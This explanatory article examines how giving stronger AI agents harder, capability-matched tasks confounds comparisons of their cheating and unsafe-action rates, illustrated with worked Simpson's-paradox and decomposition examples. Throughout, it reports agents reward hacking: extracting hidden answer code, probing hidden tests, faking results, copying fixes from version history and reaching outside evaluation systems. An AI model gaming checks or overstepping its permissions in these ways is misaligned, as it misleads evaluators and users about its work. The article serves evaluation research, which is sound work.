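# Telling task difficulty apart from shortcut availability when AI agents are tested on tasks matched to their ability

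## Why stronger agents are given harder tasks

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a folder of files or a web browser, over many steps. Companies and outside evaluators test agents by giving them tasks and scoring the results. Software called the harness gives the agent its tools, runs it until it finishes or reaches a limit, and computes the score. Some tests measure what an agent can do, and others measure how it behaves while working, such as how often it cheats, deceives its user or oversteps its permissions.

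Evaluators who compare how two models behave often give the stronger one harder tasks, so that each works near the limit of its ability. There are good reasons to do this, but harder tasks also tend to run longer and need wider permissions, and they may give the agent more ways to cheat. If the stronger model then misbehaves more often, the cause may be the model or the tasks.

### Tasks, shortcuts and unsafe actions

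METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has one of the best-known collections of agent tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained problems, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, and reviewers check any attempt that looks like cheating before METR settles the scores.

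An example shows what the reviewers look for. Suppose a task asks for the total of a million sales records, and the scoring program compares the agent's answer with a number stored in a file the agent can open. The designer expects the agent to write a short program that adds up the records. This is the honest route, meaning a way of completing the task that its designer would accept. An agent that copies the number from the file gets the same score without doing the sum. This is a shortcut, meaning a way to score well, or appear finished, that violates the task's intent or the agent's permissions.

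Real cases are similar. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the model had extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer to a task. In another task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. METR counts any behaviour as cheating if it improves a score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. Scoring well by exploiting the measurement is commonly called reward hacking.

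Reward hacking is one of several kinds of unsafe action. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June rates incidents on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or using an exploit to reach the internet. Deceptiveness covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. To measure how often such incidents occur, an evaluator defines which actions count as unsafe and reports the unsafe-action rate, the share of runs that contain at least one of them. Studies count different actions, so the rate means little without the definition used.

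### Why one set of tasks does not suit every model

The simplest design gives every model the same fixed set of tasks, but this makes cheating rates hard to compare when the models differ a lot in ability. On short, simple tasks, a strong agent completes nearly everything honestly and would gain nothing from a shortcut. A weak agent gets stuck on many of those tasks and may be able to pass them only by taking a shortcut. The strong agent's low rate of cheating might then reflect only how easy the tasks were. Very hard tasks create the opposite problem, because the weak agent fails early and may never get far enough to come across the shortcut.

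This argument assumes that agents misbehave more when they struggle. METR's observations fit this assumption. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to do so. However, the evidence is a collection of incidents from companies' reports and METR's own tests, and it does not show how much of the misbehaviour was caused by difficulty itself. Experiments with fixed task sets are needed to test whether strong models behave well on easy tasks.

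There is also a statistical reason for matching, unrelated to cheating. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, studied how the written reasoning of language models goes wrong, so they needed both right and wrong answers from each model. They used Boolean satisfiability puzzles, in which the model must decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause of a formula. They could raise the complexity of the formulas level by level, but no single level suited all five models. Qwen3-14B stayed above 90% accuracy at every level, while Llama3-8B and OLMo2-13B fell below 30% at the harder ones. For each model, Sourav and Balwani therefore kept the levels where its accuracy was between 30% and 90%, a range they describe as an ad hoc rule. The rule is based on an idea from educational testing theory, that a question is most informative when success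 is neither certain nor impossible.

Unlike agent tasks, puzzles of this sort can be made harder without giving the model new tools or permissions, because only the formula becomes more complex.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Agent tasks have no single setting that controls their difficulty. To match them to models, evaluators need a scale that can compare a small bug fix with a machine-learning project, and they usually choose the time a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) uses this scale to define a model's task-completion time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model completes with a given probability. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

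For most of its tasks METR gets the human times by hiring professionals to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and the same affordances as the agents. (An affordance is an action that the environment makes possible, such as reading a file or reaching the internet.) METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, and falls back on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks where it has no reliable measurement. The next step, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, is to fit a logistic regression for each model, which predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

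log-odds of success = b × log₂(h ÷ t)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, the odds are even and the predicted success rate is 50%. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by b.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

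### Drawing a matched set

With this scale in hand, the matching goes as follows.

1. Run each model on tasks of widely varying length and fit its curve, counting only successes by the honest route.
2. Choose a target success rate, such as 50%, where outcomes vary the most.
3. Use the curve to convert the target into a task length for each model, and draw tasks from around that length.
4. Run the model on the chosen tasks, and exchange some of them if its success rate lands far from the target.

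The result is a capability-matched task set for each model. In an invented example, a weaker model has a 50% horizon of 15 minutes and a stronger one has a horizon of eight hours, which is five doublings longer, and b is 0.6 for both. On 15-minute tasks, the weaker model succeeds half the time and the stronger one about 95% of the time. On eight-hour tasks, the stronger model succeeds half the time and the weaker one about 5% of the time. Even a band as wide as Sourav and Balwani's, 30% to 90%, gives the weaker model tasks of roughly 1 to 40 minutes and the stronger model tasks of roughly 38 minutes to 21 hours. These ranges overlap by only about two minutes, so the models share almost no tasks, and any other difference between long and short tasks in the collection is also a difference between the two models' tests.

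Counting only honest successes in the first step can greatly change the estimate of a model's ability. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted cheating attempts as failures. The estimate rose above 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and was 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded them. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. An evaluator who relied on the 270-hour figure would look for tasks far beyond the model's honest skill, making the tasks harder because the model had cheated.

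The last step includes a check because human time predicts a model's success only roughly. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A set with an average success rate of 50% can therefore consist mostly of tasks that the model either always or never solves.

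Difficulty for an AI also rises unevenly with the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours, and an evaluator who moves a weak model from 5-minute to 20-minute tasks may hardly have made its work harder. The human times also contain errors. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

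Strong models also disagree on which tasks are hard. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, tested seven models. The scores of the top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated only moderately across tasks (r = 0.42). They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra on six. The time humans take is good enough for an initial selection of tasks, but testers must use the model's own success rate without shortcuts to judge whether the tasks match its ability.

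### New suites for new models

Stronger models also end up with harder tasks even when evaluators don't try to match tasks to ability. METR, for example, measures ability by running many models on the same task suite. But a suite stops being useful once the best models solve nearly everything in it, which is called saturation. Evaluators then build a harder suite, and often never run the older models on it.

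METR has updated its own suite in this way more than once. In January 2026 it expanded the suite from the 170 tasks of the original March 2025 version to 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that already had them, partly because some were no longer available and others were far behind the best models of their time. The same update changed or removed a number of tasks, some because they were easy to reward-hack, so it altered both the length of the tasks and the shortcuts in them.

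METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already called the larger suite nearly saturated. In March METR (2026) noted that the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. It also noted that the tasks varied in topic and "messiness" as well as in length, so the kinds of task that happened to be common at a given length strongly influenced the results. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it relied on five tasks that emphasized difficult work over long horizons.

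*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a suite that includes far longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). In January, METR estimated the 50% horizon at under four minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). The November update also added more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates (Faisal, 2026), so an evaluator who matches tasks to the strongest models has to use the least certain part of the scale.

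Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is less safe than an old one. The old model has a horizon of 15 minutes and the new one a horizon of eight hours, a gap that takes about 18 months to open at the current pace. The old model gets 15-minute tasks in a closed sandbox, with a few files to edit and no access to the scoring code. The new model gets eight-hour engineering projects with internet access, which it needs for documentation and software packages, and it can read the folder that holds the scoring code. Each model completes about half of its tasks honestly, so the tasks are matched to ability as intended. The new model cheats in a larger share of its runs, but it always had access to the internet and the scoring code, while the old model never had either. The difference between their cheating rates could therefore come from the models, the available shortcuts, or both.

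## Deciding what a difference in harm is meant to show

Someone who learns that a new model acts unsafely more often than an old one may want to know one of two things. The first is whether the new model would behave worse than the old one in the same situation, which is a question about disposition. The second is how often the new model will act unsafely in the work people give it, which is a question about expected harm. The new model can compare well with the old one on one question and badly on the other, so the evaluator has to choose a question before choosing the tasks.

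A company that plans to use the new model on eight-hour engineering projects cares about expected harm. The internet connection and the readable scoring folder are part of those projects. If they lead to more damage, the company suffers it whether or not an older model would have done the same, so an estimate that left out the extra shortcuts would be too low.

A developer who wants to know whether its latest round of training made its models less honest is asking about the models' disposition. If the old model never had the scoring code within reach, its clean record is no evidence of restraint. For this developer, the extra shortcuts available to the new model are a confounder. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) describes confounding in its oldest sense as a mixing of the effects of extraneous factors with the effect of interest. In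 medicine, this can happen when doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients. In a capability-matched test, the evaluator introduces the confounder by assigning the tasks. The paper also shows that confounding depends on the population a researcher wants to draw conclusions about, so the same difference between two groups can be a biased answer to one question and a sound answer to another.

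A matched test may also be a poor guide to expected harm. It consists of tasks that the model completes about half the time, while a company may prefer to hand over work that the model nearly always finishes. To forecast harm, an evaluator needs tasks that resemble the planned work and offer similar shortcuts. The evaluator also has to consider how bad each action is, since a faked test result and a deleted database each count as one unsafe run.

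### From ability to unsafe action

In a capability-matched comparison, a model's capability leads the evaluator to select certain tasks. Those tasks determine how hard the work is and which shortcuts are available, and both can affect how often the model acts unsafely. Disposition affects the same outcome by a separate route:

capability → task selection → difficulty and shortcut availability → unsafe action

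disposition → unsafe action

Training shapes capability and disposition together, so models that differ in one often differ in the other. Tasks matched to a model's capability can therefore also correlate with its disposition, even though nobody considered disposition when choosing them.

Whether the evaluator should hold the tasks constant depends on which effect they want to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) explains this with the difference between a confounder and a mediator, which is a step through which a cause has its effect. Birth control pills can promote thrombosis through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is a cause of thrombosis. A researcher who wants the pill's net effect on thrombosis should not limit the comparison to women who are equally likely to be pregnant, because that would leave out the effect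 the pill has by preventing pregnancy.

For a company that will replace an old model and give the new one harder work, task selection is a mediator, like pregnancy, because harder work is one of the ways buying a stronger model changes the amount of harm. For a developer who asks about disposition, task selection is a confounder, because it links disposition to unsafe actions by a route unrelated to how the model behaves. The Encyclopedia stresses that no statistical test can tell a mediator from a confounder, since both can produce exactly the same data. The evaluator has to know how the tasks were assigned, and does in this case because the evaluator assigned them.

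### Disposition, difficulty and opportunity

The chain contains three possible causes of a higher unsafe-action rate: the model's disposition, the pressure that difficulty puts on it, and the availability of shortcuts. An evaluator can change each one separately. In the earlier example, an agent has to total a million sales records, and a file it can open contains the answer. Running a different model on the same files changes the disposition. Scrambling the records' format makes the honest route harder, but the agent can still open the answer file. Locking that file removes the shortcut without changing how hard the sum is.

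The effect of each cause also depends on the other. A struggling agent can copy an answer only if one is available, so difficulty may have a large effect on harm in environments with shortcuts and almost none in environments without them.

There is evidence that the same model can behave differently in a different environment. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models which complied fully with the rules in text-only settings could shift to high-risk behaviour once they had tools. The study covers a single simulated domain, so it shows that this shift can happen but not how common it is. It also found that guardrails could prevent visible harm while the models kept attempting violations. A company forecasting harm might leave out blocked attempts because they do no damage, but they are good evidence of a model's disposition. Whether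 an evaluator wants to forecast harm or measure disposition therefore affects which actions to count, as well as which tasks to use.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested how often agents broke a policy when doing so would help them finish a task. Violations were rare overall, but making the shortcut more useful or indispensable increased them more than raising the task's stakes did. This supports treating shortcuts as a separate cause of violations. However, making a shortcut indispensable also changes the task's difficulty, because the agent can no longer succeed without breaking the policy.

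Harder environments can also lower the rate of harmful choices. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) used 94 conflicts between a model's assigned goal and avoiding harm to others. Changing only the form of the response, from a sentence describing the next action to a call to one of five tools, changed the share of harmful choices. Agents chose the harmful option less often in environments where they had to discover more of the conflict for themselves. An evaluator who saw only the low rate in the most demanding environment could mistake it for evidence of a better disposition.

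### How the task mix enters the rate

To see how much the assignment of tasks can matter, sort the environments into types. A model's observed unsafe-action rate is then

observed rate = Σ (share of tasks in the type) × (unsafe-action rate in the type)

where the sum runs over all the types. This is a weighted average, and the weights come from the evaluator's choice of tasks.

In an invented example there are two types. Closed environments contain no usable shortcut, and open environments contain at least one. Two models, one weak and one strong, have identical dispositions. Both act unsafely in 1% of closed environments, perhaps by claiming to have finished when they haven't, and in 20% of open ones. The weak model's matched set is 10% open and the strong model's is 60% open. Their observed rates are

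weak: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

strong: 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4%

The strong model's rate is more than four times as high, but the whole gap of 9.5 percentage points comes from the task mix. Running more tasks of the same kinds would only measure this misleading gap more precisely.

The evaluator decides how finely to sort the environments, and a poor choice can mislead. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes a calculation that the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard published in 1882. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the Danish doctors in his data died. Based on national death rates for men of the same age, he would have expected 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But the doctors lived mostly in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard used separate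 rates for Copenhagen, the towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and the doctors looked healthy. He advised dividing the data until further division no longer changed the result.

For agents, this could mean dividing open environments into those where the agent can read the answer and those where it would have to break out of a sandbox, or dividing both types by difficulty. Researchers may divide the data by the causes of the outcome but not by its effects, a point Keiding and Clayton trace to the statistician Edward Simpson, writing in 1951. An evaluator can therefore divide runs by whether the answer file was readable at the start, which is a property of the environment, but not by whether the agent opened it, which is part of the agent's behaviour. Comparing only the runs in which the agent opened the file would ignore the good conduct of a model that seldom opens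 it.

### A safer model with a higher rate

Now suppose the strong model acts unsafely in 0.5% of closed environments and 10% of open ones, half the weak model's rate in each. With the same task sets as before, its observed rate is 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.2%, against 2.9% for the weak model. The strong model is safer in both types of environment, but its overall rate is more than twice the weak model's.

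This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in the full data disappears or reverses within subgroups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reversal requires the grouping to be related to both the outcome and the thing being compared. Here, open environments produce more unsafe actions, and a larger share of the strong model's tasks are open. If both models had the same share of open tasks, no reversal could occur. The strong model's overall rate of unsafe actions exceeds the weak model's 2.9% once open tasks make up more than about 25% of the strong model's set.

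The Encyclopedia also cites simulations suggesting that reversals are rare, with a probability below 3% when the numbers come from neutral random distributions. That estimate is not very reassuring here, because a capability-matched design can systematically give one model more of the dangerous environments. The gap can also mislead without reversing, by shrinking, growing or appearing where there is no real difference, as it did when the models were identical.

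One set of data can answer several questions. For example, von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, compared the share of confirmed cases that ended in death in China, from a study of 17 February 2020, with the share in Italy as of 9 March. Italy's rate was lower in every age group but higher overall. Most of the Chinese cases were people aged 30 to 59, while most of the Italian cases were 60 or over. The researchers distinguish the overall effect of switching country from the effect within one age group. They also ask whether Italy's approach would have done better with China's patients, and how China's overall rate would change with Italy's patients.

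The same comparisons are possible for the two models:

| Tasks used | Weak model | Strong model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own matched set | 2.9% | 6.2% | +3.3 |
| The weak model's set for both (10% open) | 2.9% | 1.45% | −1.45 |
| The strong model's set for both (60% open) | 12.4% | 6.2% | −6.2 |
| Closed environments only | 1% | 0.5% | −0.5 |
| Open environments only | 20% | 10% | −10 |

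A company that replaces the weak model with the strong one, and whose workload changes from the weak model's task set to the strong model's, should expect unsafe runs to rise from 29 to 62 per thousand. If its workload stays the same, it should expect unsafe runs to fall to between 14 and 15 per thousand. A developer asking about disposition needs the rows in which both models face the same tasks, and the strong model does better in all of them.

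### Splitting the gap

An evaluator who already has results from mismatched task sets can divide the gap into a part due to the task mix and a part due to behaviour. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published the standard method in 1955 to explain differences in rates between populations. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate the simplest version. In terms of agents and environments, it is

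task-mix part = Σ (average of the two models' rates in the type) × (difference in share)

behaviour part = Σ (average of the two models' shares of the type) × (difference in rate)

with every difference taken as strong minus weak.

For the task-mix part, the average rate is 0.75% in closed environments and 15% in open ones. The strong model's share of closed tasks is 50 points lower and its share of open tasks is 50 points higher, which gives −0.375 + 7.5, or about +7.1 points. For the behaviour part, the average shares are 65% closed and 35% open, and the strong model's rates are lower by 0.5 and 10 points. That gives −0.325 − 3.5, or about −3.8 points. The two parts add up to the observed gap of 3.3 points, because the strong model's task mix raised its overall rate more than its better behaviour lowered it.

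As Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, the method needs only the shares and the rates, so a reader can apply it to published results without seeing the transcripts. The published results must give each model's rate in each type of environment, which is impossible if a model never ran in one of them.

The averages are a convention, and other weights give different numbers. If the weak model had done the strong model's tasks, its rate would have been 12.4%, so on this comparison the task mix accounts for +9.5 points and behaviour for −6.2. Greenland and colleagues divide an observed difference into a true effect and a bias in the same way. If the evaluator instead asks how the strong model would have done on the weak model's tasks, the task mix accounts for +4.75 points and behaviour for −1.45. Kitagawa's figures lie halfway between these results. The signs agree under every choice, so the conclusion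 that the strong model behaves better holds, but the 3.8 points attributed to behaviour depend on the weights.

The spread arises because the strong model's advantage is larger in open environments, and it also gets more of them. Kitagawa's second version of the method is less tidy, but it reports this overlap separately instead of including it in the figures for task mix and behaviour. It would give +9.5 points for the task mix, −1.45 for behaviour and −4.75 for the interaction between them.

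None of these figures predicts what would happen if someone changed the environments. Opacic's *Disparity Analysis* separates descriptive methods like Kitagawa's from methods that estimate how a gap would change under an intervention. If an evaluator removed the shortcuts from all the strong model's open tasks, its rate might fall from 6.2% to 0.5%, a drop of 5.7 points rather than 7.1. This estimate assumes that the model would behave in the altered tasks as it does in the closed tasks it has already seen. That may not hold if the closed tasks were easier, because the model would still be under pressure from the difficulty of the altered tasks.

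Coarse types can also lead an evaluator to attribute a difference to the wrong source. Suppose the weak model's open tasks require a clever exploit, while the strong model's open tasks have the answer in the working folder. Both count as open, so any extra cheating caused by the easier shortcut is counted in the behaviour part. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) warn more generally, in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, that widely used decompositions can make this kind of error. An evaluator should therefore treat the behaviour part as whatever the chosen types leave unexplained, which may include more than disposition.

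### Whether a disposition exists apart from an environment

One objection is that the question about disposition makes no sense, because a model has no behaviour to measure outside an environment. The rates of 10% and 20% in the example describe a model together with a kind of task. If no mix of environments is the natural one, a comparison on a shared task set may be just as arbitrary as one on matched sets.

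Part of this is right. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing measures of propensities, meaning systematic tendencies in behaviour, on similar grounds. A single score depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark, and it mixes propensity with capability when those situations vary in difficulty. Readers therefore learn very little about a model from being told that it "cheats 6.2% of the time" unless the evaluator also describes the tasks.

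But a disposition can be relative to environments and still differ between models. The evaluator can specify a range of environment types, run both models in each type, and compare their rates. If one model has the lower rate in every type, it will also have the lower overall rate on any mix of those types, provided that both models get the same mix, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide which mix is the natural one. In the example, the strong model's rate is half the weak model's in both closed and open environments, so its overall rate is also half on any shared mix.

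Sometimes no single number can summarize how two models compare. Suppose the strong model acted unsafely in 2% of closed environments and 10% of open ones, and the weak model in 1% and 20%. On shared tasks, the weak model would have the lower overall rate if fewer than about 9% of the environments were open, and the strong model would have the lower rate if more were. Which model is safer therefore depends on the mix of environments. The separate rates still tell us something useful about disposition, because they show that the strong model cheats less when it has a shortcut and misbehaves more when it doesn't.

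For such a profile to be worth having, behaviour in one set of environments has to predict behaviour in others. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer some evidence that it can. They represent a model's propensity by a number θ that stays the same across test questions, while each question has a lower limit l and an upper limit u between which the propensity leads to success:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

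Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The parameter a sets how sharply success falls off near the limits, and A scales the curve to peak at 1. In one question the model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, so a model can fail by being too cautious or too reckless. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks.

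This is very different from studying agents that cheat, however. The researchers had deliberately pushed the models' propensities in one direction or the other, and tested them with multiple-choice questions. They also made the questions easy so that ability would not limit success. That is a sensible way to isolate a preference about risk, but it would miss any cheating that occurs only when an agent is struggling.

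In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute used scenarios closer to agents' real work, such as sorting a chief executive's messages or reviewing security alerts. They ran 23 models in 11 environments and collected more than 600,000 samples. They varied 12 features of the environments independently and measured how each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that violate norms or human intentions. They preferred measuring these changes to measuring absolute rates because one rate can have several explanations. For example, a model might seldom interfere with its own shutdown because it has little tendency to preserve itself, or because it tends not to interfere with anything people have set up. An evaluator can begin to separate these explanations by changing whether interference would prevent the shutdown.

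Some effects were consistent across models and environments. Giving a model a goal, or a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, raised unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where these features had a large effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign of a general propensity. Other effects differed between model families. Adding material irrelevant to the task made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's models less, while Google's hardly changed. The ranking of two models could therefore depend on how much irrelevant material the test environments contain, which would be visible in a profile but not in an average.

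In the same study, Järviniemi and colleagues consider differences in propensity between models particularly hard to interpret, because the models also differ in capability, training and awareness of their situation. They also adjusted their environments to bring out misbehaviour, which makes the environments less like ordinary use. Testing two models in the same environments removes the confounder that the evaluator introduced, but the models may still understand those environments differently.

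How widely a profile applies depends on the environments it was measured in. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that predicting how agents will behave across many situations takes extensive evidence from a large variety of them, partly because a few serious departures can change the overall picture of a model's safety. Closed environments provide little evidence about cheating, since they offer no shortcut to refuse. If the weak model in the example had 100 runs, only 10 would be in open environments. With its true rate of 20%, it would have about a one-in-nine chance of getting through all 10 without an unsafe action.

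## Checking what else changes when tasks get harder

In the invented example, 10% of the weak model's tasks were open, compared with 60% of the strong model's. In a real suite, nobody knows these shares until someone inspects the tasks, so an evaluator should do that before comparing unsafe-action rates. Harder tasks can acquire extra shortcuts in several ways, most of which leave traces an inspector can look for, such as a readable scoring file or an internet connection.

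Counting how often agents cheat can't replace this inspection, because the count can rise even when the available shortcuts stay the same. In the puzzle games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), every difficulty level had the same two shortcuts, but most models cheated more as the games got harder.

### Scoring code and tests the agent can see

Short tasks often have a single right answer, which the designer can keep outside the agent's environment. Harder tasks are more likely to require the agent to improve something as much as possible, such as a program's speed or a model's accuracy. The agent then has to measure its progress, so the designer gives it the scoring code or a set of tests, as METR does in RE-Bench, its collection of machine-learning research tasks. If the agent can read the scoring code, it can look for weaknesses in it, and if it can edit the code, it can change what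 the code measures.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) ran 13 models on four families of multi-step tasks. One family asked agents to speed up programs, so the score depended on a measurement that an agent could try to distort. All seven models with an overall cheating rate above 1% cheated most often in this family. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a cheating rate of 14.5% there and 7.5% on data pipelines. The families differ in other ways too, so the measurement may not fully explain the higher rates.

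Visible tests also cover a smaller share of the work as a project grows. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The paper measures reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The paper attributes this growth mainly to the number of ways features can interact, which rises much faster than the number of visible tests.

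In one extreme case, an agent submitted a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But an agent that honestly tried and failed to make its features work together would also show a gap, so the measure probably overstates deliberate cheating.

### Intermediate results the agent can fake

In a long workflow, each stage uses the output of the one before. The harness would have to redo much of the work to check every intermediate result, so a designer may only have it check that the right files exist in the right format. An agent can then pass the check by inventing a plausible result instead of doing that stage's work.

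Skipping steps or inventing their results was the most common kind of cheating Thaman found, accounting for 31% of all exploits. In one run, the agent had to train a machine-learning model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, inferred that the program would never load the trained model, and handed in made-up figures with an empty model file. The submission passed the visible checks, and only a recalculation on hidden data exposed it.

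Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The jump probably came from the grading, because agents could check their own work on the first four steps, but the fifth was graded against data they couldn't see. An evaluator who recorded only chain length would miss that the longer chains also contained a different kind of step. Each model ran only five chains of each length, so the curve for any single model is rough.

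Long tasks may also let an agent submit interim versions for feedback, which is how GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about hidden tests. METR flagged every attempt that model made at several informative long tasks as cheating, so discarding those attempts left no data for these tasks. METR can't tell from the flags alone whether these tasks had easier shortcuts or the model cheated because solving them honestly was too hard.

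### Wider access and published solutions

A short exercise can run in a sealed container, but a large project may need internet access or administrator rights. The permissions an agent needs to complete the project honestly may also let it take a shortcut.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. The agents had internet access so that they could install the software they needed, but CAISI found that o3 had used it to read newer versions of the code, in which somebody had already fixed the bug.

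Designers who want difficult, realistic tasks often take them from the history of real projects, which also contains the solutions. A solution may be on a public website, in a later release of the software, or in the version history stored with the project. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the version history. CAISI's *Background* cites a test by Scale AI in which blocking access to a site that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%.

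Some permissions are unrelated to what the task requires. Wang and colleagues found a benchmark whose database questions only required comparing answers, yet the program running them had administrator rights and control over other containers on the same machine. They note that excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark alone but make other flaws much worse.

Wider access can also make an agent's misconduct more harmful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The same conduct could not have reached anyone outside a sealed container.

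### Less human testing

Trying out an eight-hour task takes a person a full working day, so long tasks are likely to get fewer human attempts before release than 15-minute ones, as METR's reliance on estimated times suggests. Without a full attempt, a designer may not notice that the tests accept a wrong solution or reject every right one. The first flaw creates a shortcut, and the second makes a shortcut the only way to pass.

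Both faults turned up in SWE-Bench Pro, whose designers wanted longer and more realistic tasks than those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them (27.4%) to be broken, while experienced software engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Other tests required details that the instructions didn't mention.

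OpenAI's audits don't show that the harder benchmark has more flaws. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems in the older benchmark that models often failed, and found flaws in at least 59.4% of them. It did not examine the easy problems in the same way. Selecting tasks by failure rate also tends to pick out broken ones, because a task that nobody can solve looks very hard.

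An impossible task can bring out behaviour that a solvable one would not. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking challenge that the institute had accidentally made unsolvable. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. An evaluator comparing models would need to know that the task could not be solved honestly before treating this run as evidence about how the model behaves on hard tasks.

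### Longer runs

An agent that takes more steps opens more files and tries more commands, so it has more chances to come across a shortcut. Suppose that at each step it has a probability p of meeting a usable one, and that the steps are independent. The probability of meeting at least one shortcut in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance of meeting a shortcut at each step, is 0.5%, the agent will meet at least one in 9.5% of 20-step runs and 63% of 200-step runs. Suppose it uses one in ten of the shortcuts it meets, however long the run. It will then cheat in about 1.0% of 20-step runs and 9.5% of 200-step runs. The measured cheating rate is almost ten times as high on the long tasks, although the agent is no more likely to use a shortcut when it meets one.

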